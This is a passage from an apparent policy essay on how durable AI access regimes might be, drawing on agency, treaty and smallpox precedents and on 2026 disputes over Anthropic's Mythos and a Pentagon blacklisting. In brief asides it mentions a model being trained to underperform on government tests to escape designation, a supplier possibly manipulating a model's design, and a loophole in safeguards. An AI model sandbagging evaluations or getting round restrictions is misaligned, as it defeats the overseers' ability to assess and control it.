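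In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) asked whether features that limit a president's influence help an agency last. Half of the agencies in this study lasted ten years or less. He found that creating an agency by statute raised its chance of surviving 15 years by 10 to 15 percentage points, and its chance of surviving 50 years by 20 to 30 points. The estimates below convert his coefficients into multiples of an agency's expected lifetime.

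| Feature | Effect on lifetime | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 1.6 times as long | 1.1 to 2.3 |
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | 4.1 times | 1.5 to 11.3 |
| Fixed terms for leaders | 1.5 times | 0.8 to 2.9 |
| Limit on members from one party | 3.2 times | 1.1 to 9.4 |
| Run by a board or commission | 0.5 times | 0.3 to 0.8 |

The ranges are wide because some of these features were rare. Only 23 agencies had a party limit, for instance. The last row still suggests a risk for the five-member AI Access Commission imagined earlier. With fixed terms and a party limit, it would have an expected lifetime about two and a half times that of an ordinary bureau created by statute (1.5 × 3.2 × 0.5 ≈ 2.4). If those two features stopped working, its expected lifetime would be half that of the bureau, because only the disadvantage of being a commission would remain. Lewis's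 data end in 1997, when the law still protected many commissioners from dismissal. After *Slaughter*, his estimates for fixed terms and party limits are probably too favourable.

Lewis argues that the pattern arises because a new president may hold very different views from the last one, while the views of the typical member of Congress change slowly. An agency that the president cannot steer will therefore tend to stay close to what Congress wants, and Congress will have less reason to abolish it. Lewis had no direct measure of agencies' policies, so he assumed this part of the argument rather than testing it. If it is right, insulating an agency from the president gives little protection when Congress turns against the restriction.

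An agency that survives its first years may still be at risk. Carpenter and Lewis argue in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that politicians end an agency only after they have learned what it does. They found that the risk did not simply fall with age, contrary to the economist Downs's 1967 claim that older bureaus are less likely to die. An AI agency that had outlasted one hostile president might have survived only because few people had yet noticed the burdens it placed on them.

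Access rules are more like programmes than like whole agencies, because a government can end a programme and keep the agency that ran it. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) examined what happened under later Congresses to all 2,059 domestic federal programmes enacted between 1971 and 2003. According to Good Authority's summary of the results, *The Policy Consequences of the 2010 Election*, a programme's chance of being ended doubled when the party that had the majority at enactment lost 10% of its seats across the two chambers. When that party gained 10%, the chance fell by 80%.

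A programme with a 2% chance of ending each year has an 82% chance of lasting ten years (0.98¹⁰). If its sponsors lost a tenth of their seats at once and did not win them back, the annual risk would rise to 4%, and the chance of lasting ten years would fall to 66% (0.96¹⁰). An election can therefore double a programme's annual risk of ending and still leave it more likely than not to last a decade.

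Congress had enacted these programmes, so a basis in law did not make them permanent. Farmers or students who receive federal money know that they will lose it if a programme ends, and they can lobby to keep it. The people an access rule protects do not know that it protects them, because the attack it is meant to prevent has not happened, but the firms that want the rule lifted know what it costs them. Access rules may therefore be more vulnerable than the average programme in the study.

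### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

These studies all record whether a body exists, but a body can lose its independence and still exist. The NRC, whose consent every buyer of a reactor needs, is an example. Congress created it in 1974 because its predecessor had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Its five members serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. By law, the president could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

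In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit their important regulations to the White House for review and to follow his and the attorney general's interpretation of the law. In May he ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules within 18 months and to decide each application for a new reactor within 18 months. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order called for capping those fees to enforce the deadlines, so a slow review would cost the agency money. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029, without giving a reason. No president had ever dismissed an NRC commissioner. A year later *Slaughter* removed most of the doubt about his power to do so.

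The May order also let some decisions bypass the NRC's usual review. If the Energy or Defense Department has already tested a reactor design and shown it works safely, the NRC is to examine only the new risks of civilian use. Both departments answer to the president. An AI agency could be bypassed in the same way if, say, the Commerce Department could certify that a model was safe and the agency had to accept the result.

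Supporters of these changes have a reasonable case. Licensing a reactor had often taken many years, and excessive caution also causes deaths if it prolongs the use of coal. The pressure came from Congress as well as the president. In 2024 large majorities of both parties had passed the ADVANCE Act, which told the NRC to license reactors more efficiently. Faster decisions may be just as safe, but serious reactor accidents are so rare that a year or two without one would be little evidence of that.

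The effect on independence is easier to see, because an NRC commissioner who refuses an application that the White House favours now risks dismissal, although the agency still reviews licence transfers and inspects plants. The Select Agent Program's leaders never had protection from dismissal, but the program depends less on their courage because the statute itself bars certain people and requires registration. An AI law written the same way would leave officials fewer decisions that a president could influence, though Congress would have to correct any mistakes in the law.

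### Are statutes durable or just popular?

A restriction needs broad support to become a statute, and broad support would help it last in any form. The 2002 law on select agents passed the Senate by 98 votes to none, months after letters containing anthrax had killed five people. A president who wanted to repeal it would have found few allies. Biden's AI order never needed a vote in Congress, and it might have failed one. If popularity explains why the law lasted and the order didn't, turning an unpopular access rule into a statute will achieve less than Lewis's figures suggest.

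Popularity alone could produce the gap of 10 to 15 percentage points that Lewis estimated between statutes and executive orders. Suppose that popular rules are 40 points more likely than unpopular ones to last 15 years, and that the share of popular rules is 30 points higher among statutes than among executive orders. Statutes would then be 12 points (0.4 × 0.3) more likely than orders to last 15 years, even if legal form had no effect.

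He was aware of the problem and controlled for what an agency did, whether different parties controlled Congress and the presidency when it began, and how far the president's views were from those of the House. The advantage of statutes remained. But he had no measure of how strongly an agency's clients supported it, which he acknowledged would have been ideal. Creation under divided government had no detectable effect on how long an agency lasted, which counts somewhat against the hope that an AI law will last because both parties had to agree to it.

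Laws that survived a government that wanted to repeal them are the best evidence that legal form itself matters. In 2017 Republicans controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress and had promised for seven years to repeal President Obama's health care law. Polls had shown more opposition than support for most of that time. The main repeal effort still failed in the Senate, by 49 votes to 51. An executive order with the same content would have ended in January, when the new president took office. Later that year Congress did remove the penalty for going without insurance, which was one of the law's main parts, and the administration cut spending on outreach.

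The pathogen rules also changed with almost every administration, even though governments of both parties wanted to control dangerous experiments. This is some evidence that a popular aim does not keep a rule stable if each new president can freely rewrite the details.

### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

Researchers could compare restrictions that had nearly equal support but took different legal forms. Some bills pass by a vote or two, while others fail by the same margin and a president then adopts much of their content by executive order. If the statutes outlasted the orders after the next change of party, popularity would be unlikely to explain the difference. To reliably detect a 15-point gap in survival rates, such as 65% against 50%, a study would need about 170 cases of each kind. No single field has that many, so researchers would have to combine areas such as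 environmental, financial and health policy, some of which may have little bearing on AI.

The next change of party in the White House, which could come as early as January 2029, will be a more direct test. Researchers could record how each AI restriction works before the change and again a year or two later. Counting only which restrictions still exist would repeat the weakness of the earlier studies, so researchers should also count the applications refused, the vetting staff, the inspections they carried out and the times an agency acted against the president's stated wishes. A statutory programme that kept its name but stopped refusing anyone would count as a failure, unless its applicants had changed too.

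Congress could also create a test by passing the statute that the 2026 pathogen policy calls for, because only the legal basis of the rules would change, while the subject and many of the laboratories would stay the same. Governments changed the pathogen rules in five of the years from 2014 to 2026, or about once every two and a half years. If changes kept coming at random at that rate, a four-year term would have a 19% chance of passing without one, so a single term without a change under the new law would be weak evidence. Eight years without a change would happen by chance only about 4% of the time.

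## Do international restrictions survive a change of government?

Supporters of treaties expect international restrictions to outlast domestic ones, because a president who breaks a promise to another state may lose whatever that state gave in return.

### Do treaties outlast executive agreements?

For most international commitments, an American president can choose between a treaty and a congressional-executive agreement, which needs only ordinary majorities in both houses. Oona Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, argued in 2008 that a president acting alone would generally find it harder to leave such an agreement than a treaty. But Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, found that treaties last longer.

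He used the State Department's yearly list of treaties in force to follow agreements that the United States made between 1982 and 2012. With survival analysis, he estimated how likely an agreement on the list one year was to be missing the next. Treaties dropped off the list more slowly than other agreements, even after he controlled for subject, partner country, president and divided government.

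In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) objects that Nyarko ignored how long the parties meant each agreement to last. For example, the United States and Taiwan made four agreements on food aid between 1957 and 1967, each with new quantities and conditions. By Nyarko's measure, each would count as a failure when it ended, although the two governments went on cooperating. Koremenos took a random sample of 234 agreements from around the world, 76 of which included the United States. Among those 76, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have an end date.

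Suppose, using invented numbers, that governments break 1% of both executive agreements and treaties each year, and that 60% of the executive agreements but only 10% of the treaties expire after five years. After ten years, 36% of the executive agreements (0.4 × 0.99¹⁰) and 81% of the treaties (0.9 × 0.99¹⁰) would still be in force, even though governments broke both kinds at the same rate.

Koremenos also points out that a permanent promise may require very little. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 had an end date, but it set export quotas that importing countries had to enforce. She thinks it committed the United States to more than the convention against racial discrimination, which has no end date.

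As with statutes, popularity also complicates the comparison. The treaties in Nyarko's data had broad support in the Senate from the start, so they might have lasted just as long if they had been made as executive agreements.

### Changes of leader and broken alliances

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied alliances between two countries from 1919 to 2001. To avoid the problem of planned endings, they counted only cases where a government broke an alliance before its scheduled end. They looked at changes of leader in which the new leader drew support from different groups in society than the previous one had. These changes were associated with broken alliances in non-democracies but had no effect on the chance of an early end in democracies.

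Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, found that democracies were also more consistent than other countries in their United Nations votes and economic sanctions, but were just as likely to change their trade policy when a leader with different supporters took over. An access regime for AI is similar to trade policy in that particular companies would profit from a change.

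Selection also limits this evidence, because a leader who expects the opposition to reject an alliance may not sign it, or may agree to only a few years. Alliances also differ from access rules. A promise to help an ally in a war may require little for decades, while a restriction on a product reduces its maker's sales every day. The data also end in 2001, and between 2002 and 2019 the United States left three major nuclear agreements, each time under a Republican president who had succeeded a Democrat.

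### How five nuclear agreements fared

| Agreement | Form in American law | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Treaty, approved 83–15 | In force since 1970; North Korea announced its exit | North Korea's weapons programme |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Treaty, approved 88–2 | US withdrew in 2002 | New president |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Treaty, approved 93–5 | US withdrew in 2019 | Russian violation, then a new president's response |
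| New START, 2010 | Treaty, approved 71–26 | Ended in February 2026 | Expiry date |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Political commitment | US left in 2018 | New president |

The Iran nuclear deal is the clearest example of how a change of government can affect international restrictions. Iran agreed not to enrich uranium above 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in bombs, and to keep its stockpile under 300 kilograms for 15 years. In return, the United States and other powers lifted sanctions. President Obama did not ask the Senate for its consent, and he would not have got it. In September 2015, 58 of the 100 senators voted to move ahead with a resolution against the deal, two short of the 60 they needed. Months earlier, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran in an open letter that the next president could undo an agreement made without congressional approval.

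President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China stayed in. But the renewed American sanctions threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran, so the remaining parties could not deliver the benefits they had promised. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60%. Having several parties therefore does little to protect an agreement if one of them controls most of the benefits.

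The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty shows that a ratified treaty can end in much the same way. It limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, on the theory that neither side would attack if it could not block retaliation. President George W. Bush wanted wider defences against countries such as North Korea, so in December 2001 he gave six months' notice of withdrawal, without accusing Russia of a violation. The Senate's almost unanimous support for the treaty in 1972 did not prevent this.

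The INF Treaty is harder to classify. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them. In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, but stayed in the treaty and pressed Russia to comply. Russia denied the charge and made accusations of its own. In February 2019 the Trump administration gave six months' notice under the treaty's withdrawal clause. It also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. A different president might have stayed in the treaty longer, but staying could not have restored a limit that Russia was already ignoring.

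New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It was to last ten years, with one possible extension of up to five. A change of government prolonged it. Trump's first administration left office without agreeing on an extension, and President Biden arranged the full five years two days before the treaty would have lapsed. In 2022 Russia refused to let inspections resume after a pause for the pandemic, and in 2023 it suspended its participation, though it said it would respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in place, so its limits lapsed without either country having to withdraw.

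The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the best record of surviving changes of government. It bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons, and inspectors check the civilian nuclear material of the members it bars. Iran stayed in after its 1979 revolution, and Russia took over the Soviet Union's place in 1991. The treaty first had a limited term, which Koremenos says states chose because they could not predict how the agreement would work. The members made the term indefinite in 1995.

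North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, suspended it a day before it would have taken effect, and announced it again in January 2003. It tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors had found signs in 1992 that it was hiding plutonium, so its exit followed suspected cheating, not a change of government in Pyongyang. A change of government in Washington may have contributed, since the Bush administration was more sceptical than its predecessor of a 1994 deal that had frozen North Korea's reactors. Most members of the treaty never had both the means and the wish to build a bomb, so their staying is weak evidence of its strength. Iraq and Libya also ran secret nuclear weapons programmes while they were members.

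While the four treaties in the table were in force, the White House changed party 19 times, counting each treaty separately. Two of those changes (about 11%) led to US withdrawal. The Iran deal, which was not a treaty, did not survive its first change of party. This suggests that treaties last better, but these are famous cases that may not be typical, and the same election can count several times.

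Such exits may become more common. In January 2026 Trump ordered departments to begin withdrawing the United States from a list of international organisations, conventions and treaties, according to the memorandum reprinted in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Vaccines and Global Health The Week in Review* (2026). The list included the UN climate convention of 1992, which the Senate had approved.

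### Two laboratories for smallpox

The control of the smallpox virus resembles an AI access regime more closely than any arms treaty does, because it restricts who may hold the virus and what they may do with it. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). A vaccination campaign led by the World Health Organization (WHO) had wiped out the disease by 1980, but laboratories still had the virus.

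About 75 laboratories reported holding the smallpox virus in the mid-1970s. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at Birmingham's medical school in England, died of smallpox after working above a laboratory that studied the virus. WHO asked laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over, and by 1984 only two official stocks were left, in Atlanta and Moscow. Sandakhchiev's *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks* points out that these cities had housed the main research centres for the eradication campaign. The American stock belongs to the CDC. The Russian one moved in 1994 to Vector, a laboratory in Siberia that Sandakhchiev directed.

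The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, sets the rules by resolution. In 1996 the members agreed on a plan to destroy both stocks of the smallpox virus. In 1999 they authorised the two laboratories to keep them temporarily for research, and 27 years later the laboratories still have them. A committee of experts approves or rejects each proposal to work with live virus, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The committee also oversees inspections and the sharing of the virus's DNA with other researchers, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

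Since 2007 WHO has had a mandate to inspect each smallpox virus repository every two years and publish a report, after removing sensitive details. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists eight inspections in Atlanta and seven at Vector in Russia since 2009. Gaps between inspections have often reached three years, and Vector went without one from February 2019 to October 2023. Inspectors returned to Vector in October 2023 and November 2025, while Russia was at war in Ukraine and most other scientific cooperation with the West had stopped.

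So the two-site rule survived the end of the Soviet Union, several changes of party in Washington and a European war, but it did not keep the Soviet government from misusing the virus. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, said after defecting in 1992 that the programme had produced tonnes of smallpox virus for weapons. Moscow was one of the two approved sites at the time. Visits to the approved laboratories are a poor way to find such a programme. Inspectors usually come by arrangement, after a laboratory has shut down and decontaminated its rooms for yearly maintenance, and they check safety and security there, not whether the country has more virus elsewhere.

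Forgotten samples are another gap. The Scientist's *Smallpox Vials Found in FDA Storage* reports that staff clearing a government storage room in Maryland in 2014 found 16 vials from the 1950s, some of which contained smallpox virus. The vials had been outside the official system for decades. Scientists may also no longer need a sample. In 2017 Canadian researchers announced that they had built the related horsepox virus from DNA pieces ordered by mail. Similarly, a rule about who may hold Mythos would weaken if rivals trained an equally capable AI model.

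### The American exit from WHO

The United States began leaving WHO in 2020 under Trump, stayed under Biden from 2021, and began leaving again in January 2025, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026). Within a week of the January 2025 announcement, an internal memo ordered CDC staff to stop all work with WHO, including online meetings, as Dolbey's *CDC ordered to abruptly halt WHO cooperation* reports. On 22 January 2026 the government declared the withdrawal complete, having stopped its funding and recalled its personnel, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026).

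WHO and the United States disagree about whether the United States has left. WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, but when the United States joined in 1948 it reserved the right to leave after giving a year's notice and paying its dues for that fiscal year, according to Ahram Online's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May*. The United States gave notice but did not pay its dues for 2024 or 2025, so WHO does not recognise the departure as legally binding, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Assembly Declines Argentina's Withdrawal*. In May 2026 member states agreed to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if about $280 million remained unpaid, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*.

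The inspections have continued so far. From 27 April to 1 May 2026, three months after the declared exit, a WHO team inspected the laboratory in Atlanta. WHO (2026) reported that the laboratory still met international standards and that nothing needed immediate correction. It asked for a plan to deal with smaller points. Presumably either the CDC got an exception from the ban on contact or the ban had lapsed by then.

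The exit probably changes the legal position less than it seems to. Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and WHO needed consent to inspect an American government laboratory before January 2026, as it does now. The United States also has a good reason to keep consenting, because if it turned inspectors away, Russia could do the same, and outsiders would lose their regular inspections of Vector.

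But the arrangement is now weaker. American officials take no part in WHO's decisions about the stocks, and a future official who found the inspections inconvenient could cite the withdrawal as a reason to refuse them. Health experts quoted in Talk With Rattan's *Trump's W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025) feared that the withdrawal would undo preparations against an outbreak and that other countries might follow. The next inspection in Atlanta is due around the spring of 2028.

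### What the lasting arrangements share

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the smallpox rules and Urenco's treaties have each lasted more than 40 years. All three mainly keep a capability from spreading to others, while the arrangements that collapsed limited what a member could build for itself. The United States gained the right to build a class of missiles when it left the INF Treaty, but it would gain no comparable right by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which already lets it keep nuclear weapons.

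A new president might keep some promises in an AI treaty and break others. A ban on sending the weights of Mythos abroad would preserve an American advantage, so presidents of either party might want to keep it. A promise to withhold Mythos's dangerous capabilities from customers at home would cost American companies money, so a new president would have more reason to break it.

The three lasting arrangements also benefit those they exclude. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can get help with civilian nuclear power, Urenco's customers get fuel, and WHO's smallpox research has produced antiviral drugs that doctors have used against mpox, a related disease. These benefits come from several sources, whereas most of what Iran received in 2015 depended on one American president.

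None of the three needs a new agreement every few years to stay in force, either. New START did, and it ended when the two governments failed to reach one. Bad arrangements also last longer when they can continue without a new agreement. The smallpox stocks still exist despite a 1996 plan to destroy them, partly because the members could not agree on a new date.

Inspection helps, but it does not explain the difference, since the INF Treaty and New START also had inspectors. Legal form does not explain it either, since the two-site rule for smallpox rests on recommendations, the weakest form of the three, and has lasted 42 years, longer than the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (30 years) or the INF Treaty (31 years).

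### Separating legal form from shared interest

If governments keep agreements because of shared interest, they will probably keep some that are not legally binding. The United States did this with SALT II, a treaty limiting American and Soviet long-range weapons. President Carter signed it in 1979, but the Senate never approved it. Ronald Reagan campaigned against the treaty, but as president he kept to its main limits until 1986 because he did not want the Soviet Union to exceed them.

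The end of New START offers a similar test of whether a treaty or shared interest keeps countries within a limit. The treaty's cap of 1,550 deployed warheads each for the United States and Russia expired in February 2026, but an arms race would still be expensive for both. If both remain near 1,550 in 2030, shared interest will be the likelier explanation. If either adds hundreds of warheads soon after the expiry, the treaty was probably holding it back, although it could also be responding to China's growing arsenal. Without inspections, outsiders will find the warheads harder to count.

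The smallpox inspection due in 2028 will test the same thing in another way. If the United States admits the inspectors again, it will have kept to the rule for more than two years after declaring that it had left the organisation that made it. If it refuses them, that would suggest that membership mattered more than the 2026 inspection implied.

Researchers could also repeat Nyarko's study with the measure that Leeds and colleagues used, counting only agreements that a government left early. They would compare treaties with executive agreements that covered the same subject, had the same planned length and had similar support in Congress. If treaties still lasted longer, neither expiry dates nor initial popularity could easily explain the result.

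Trump's first term allows a rough comparison between a treaty, New START, and a non-treaty agreement, the Iran deal. He denounced both, and had inherited both from Obama. He left the Iran deal after 16 months but stayed in New START for all four years. This suggests that treaty status helps an agreement survive, but New START also gave American inspectors access to Russian missile bases and had the support of senior American military officers. In the same term, Trump left the INF Treaty, which had won more Senate votes than New START.

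## Can a lasting regime be turned to other ends?

The rules on select agents, reactor licences and smallpox stocks are worth copying as long as the people who apply them still want to prevent accidents and attacks. A successor with other aims would inherit the same powers. Whoever runs an access regime for AI decides which companies, agencies and countries get the strongest models, and could use those decisions to reward supporters or weaken opponents. Protections that make the regime hard to repeal would also make this abuse harder to stop.

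American broadcasting had a similar problem. Television stations need federal licences, partly to keep their signals from interfering with each other. In September 1972 a White House tape recorded President Nixon predicting "damnable, damnable problems" for The Washington Post, which was investigating Watergate and had television licences to renew. Within months, groups that included Nixon supporters challenged the licences of the company's two Florida stations. The Post kept both after a costly legal fight. Earlier governments had created the licensing power for a different purpose, so Nixon did not need a new power over television.

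An abused AI regime could do more damage. If a government gave a model like Mythos only to its friends, they could repair their systems while its critics stayed exposed to hackers.

Whether entrenchment is worth this risk depends on how likely and how harmful the abuse is. Suppose again that a new president has a 20% chance of wanting to end a useful restriction, and also a 5% chance of wanting to abuse it. If entrenchment made both the restriction and the abuse permanent, it would do more good than harm as long as the abuse was less than four times as harmful as losing the restriction (20/5 = 4). Someone who thinks control of the best models could decide elections would consider the abuse far more than four times as harmful.

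### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department had always barred it from using Claude, the company's AI model, for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it did not think Claude was safe for either purpose.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

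Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth ordered the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, no other American company had received this designation. Hegseth relied on two laws that had to be challenged in different courts, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

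| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Claim of retaliation for speech | Upheld | Rejected |
| Practical effect | Blocks the wider bans on Anthropic | Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and defence work |
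| Next step | Government's appeal against an earlier, temporary order was pending in October | Anthropic's request for a rehearing was pending in November |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government justified its three actions only with a four-page memorandum, written after two of them had been taken. Officials first argued that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after delivery, but later conceded that it could not. Their remaining argument was that they could not trust a company that had become hostile in the press. Lin thought the department had contradicted this by continuing to negotiate a contract with Anthropic after the designation.

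The appeals court in Washington accepted the security argument. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). He also warned that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during a military operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). At a hearing in May, he had said that assurances about the current model were of little value because the department would need a very different one within three months (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

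This argument is better than the one about a back door, because a customer cannot easily inspect a model and the supplier replaces it often. But the same is true of every AI supplier, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in Washington, argued that a supplier that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its limits is not the kind of danger the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

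On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier (2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to other kinds of threat (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

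The 2018 act had outlasted two changes of party in the White House by the time Hegseth used it. If its critics are right, he repurposed it by applying a law against sabotage to a disagreement over contract terms.

### Testing, export controls and a secret framework

In response to the hacking ability of Mythos, Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that set up voluntary testing of new models. The National Security Agency (NSA) would measure their cyber capabilities with classified tests and decide which counted as "covered frontier models". Developers would give the government access to these for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", whom the developers and the government would choose together. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, which Trump feared would stifle innovation.

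The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor sets a date by which anyone else may use the model. The government and a developer could therefore agree to restrict a model to a small group indefinitely.

On 12 June, before any such testing could have begun, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. According to the Brennan Center, another company had apparently warned officials about a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The government soon let vetted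 defenders use Mythos again, and both models were available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

Meanwhile, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. On 26 June it offered the model only to a small group of partners and gave the government their names. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the company as saying it did so at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

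Officials reportedly finished the testing framework in early August but did not publish it. In November they were still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

On 29 September Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company that missed these dates would not be breaking the law, but after the events of June it might still fear the consequences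 of breaking its promise.

### The administration's security case

Anyone who finds a flaw in a public model's safeguards, including a hostile government, can use the model's hacking ability. Congress had passed no law for such cases, but export controls let officials act without waiting for public comments. A senior official told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter to Anthropic, was "fixing a problem".

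The interruptions were also short. Anthropic's public model was unavailable for 19 days, and OpenAI's broad launch came 12 days after the limited one. Even a small chance of preventing a serious attack could justify such delays. The Center for American Progress, which wants Congress to limit these powers, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

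The government has reasons to keep its tests and findings secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them and so escape designation, and attackers could learn which weaknesses officials had found. These risks do not explain why the government will not say who may become a trusted partner or how long a review can last.

The Pentagon's designation is harder to justify on security grounds. In February the government punished Anthropic for restricting a model too much, and in June it stepped in because the restrictions were too weak. The two decisions are consistent if the American government wants to use the best models freely while keeping foreigners from doing so. That aim may be reasonable for a country with dangerous rivals, but it would also leave one government with a very powerful tool and few outsiders able to refuse its demands.

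### The critics' case: licensing without law

The Center for American Progress, a think tank on the left, argues that the steps taken so far together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. After 12 June, a developer could hardly treat a government request as optional. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, also describes an involuntary licensing regime. Its main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements for approval.

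Without public criteria, outsiders could not detect favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines the government secretly accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting its Democratic counterpart. A rejected applicant would have no published rule to cite and might not know that a rival had been accepted. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened.

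Critics also doubt that the government can do the testing well. The Brennan Center reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares responsibility for the tests with the NSA and the Treasury, has lost a third of its staff. The order has no provision for cases where officials are still testing after 30 days or disagree with a developer about a flaw. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that suddenly cutting off foreign users undermines the government's programme to sell American AI abroad.

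Courts can do little about much of this. Judge Lin could examine the Pentagon's reasons because the law required officials to give some. The request to OpenAI produced no formal order to challenge. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary rules on court review, so companies are left mainly with constitutional claims.

These events weaken one form of the argument against durable regimes. The government gained influence over who could use the strongest models without any statute on access, so refusing to pass one would not prevent abuse and might leave that power with the fewest limits. The argument still applies to a statute that gives officials wide discretion, because the next president would have that discretion with firmer legal backing.

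### Peterson's model of political turnover

*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) explains how clear public rules, which seem the obvious remedy for secret ones, can help a hostile successor. Peterson writes about AI in public administration, where officials use models to draft decisions and process cases. He does not discuss who may use dangerous capabilities.

The model has three stages. First, lawmakers set up safeguards. Agencies then adopt AI under pressure to save time and money, with written criteria and records so that others can check its decisions. Finally, a new executive takes over and is autocratic with probability δ (delta) and otherwise democratic. An autocratic executive can break the law openly or look for abuses that pass review.

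Peterson divides possible government actions into clearly permitted, clearly forbidden and contested ones. A review procedure marks each action "pass" or "flag". Records make forbidden actions easier to catch, which deters open abuse. But if the criteria for contested actions are stable, insiders can learn which versions pass, a boundary Peterson calls the "alignment surface". Once a system deters blatant violations, making it both easier to audit and more standardised can increase total risk. He also finds that later democratic governments may struggle to undo the system, because their agencies have come to depend on it.

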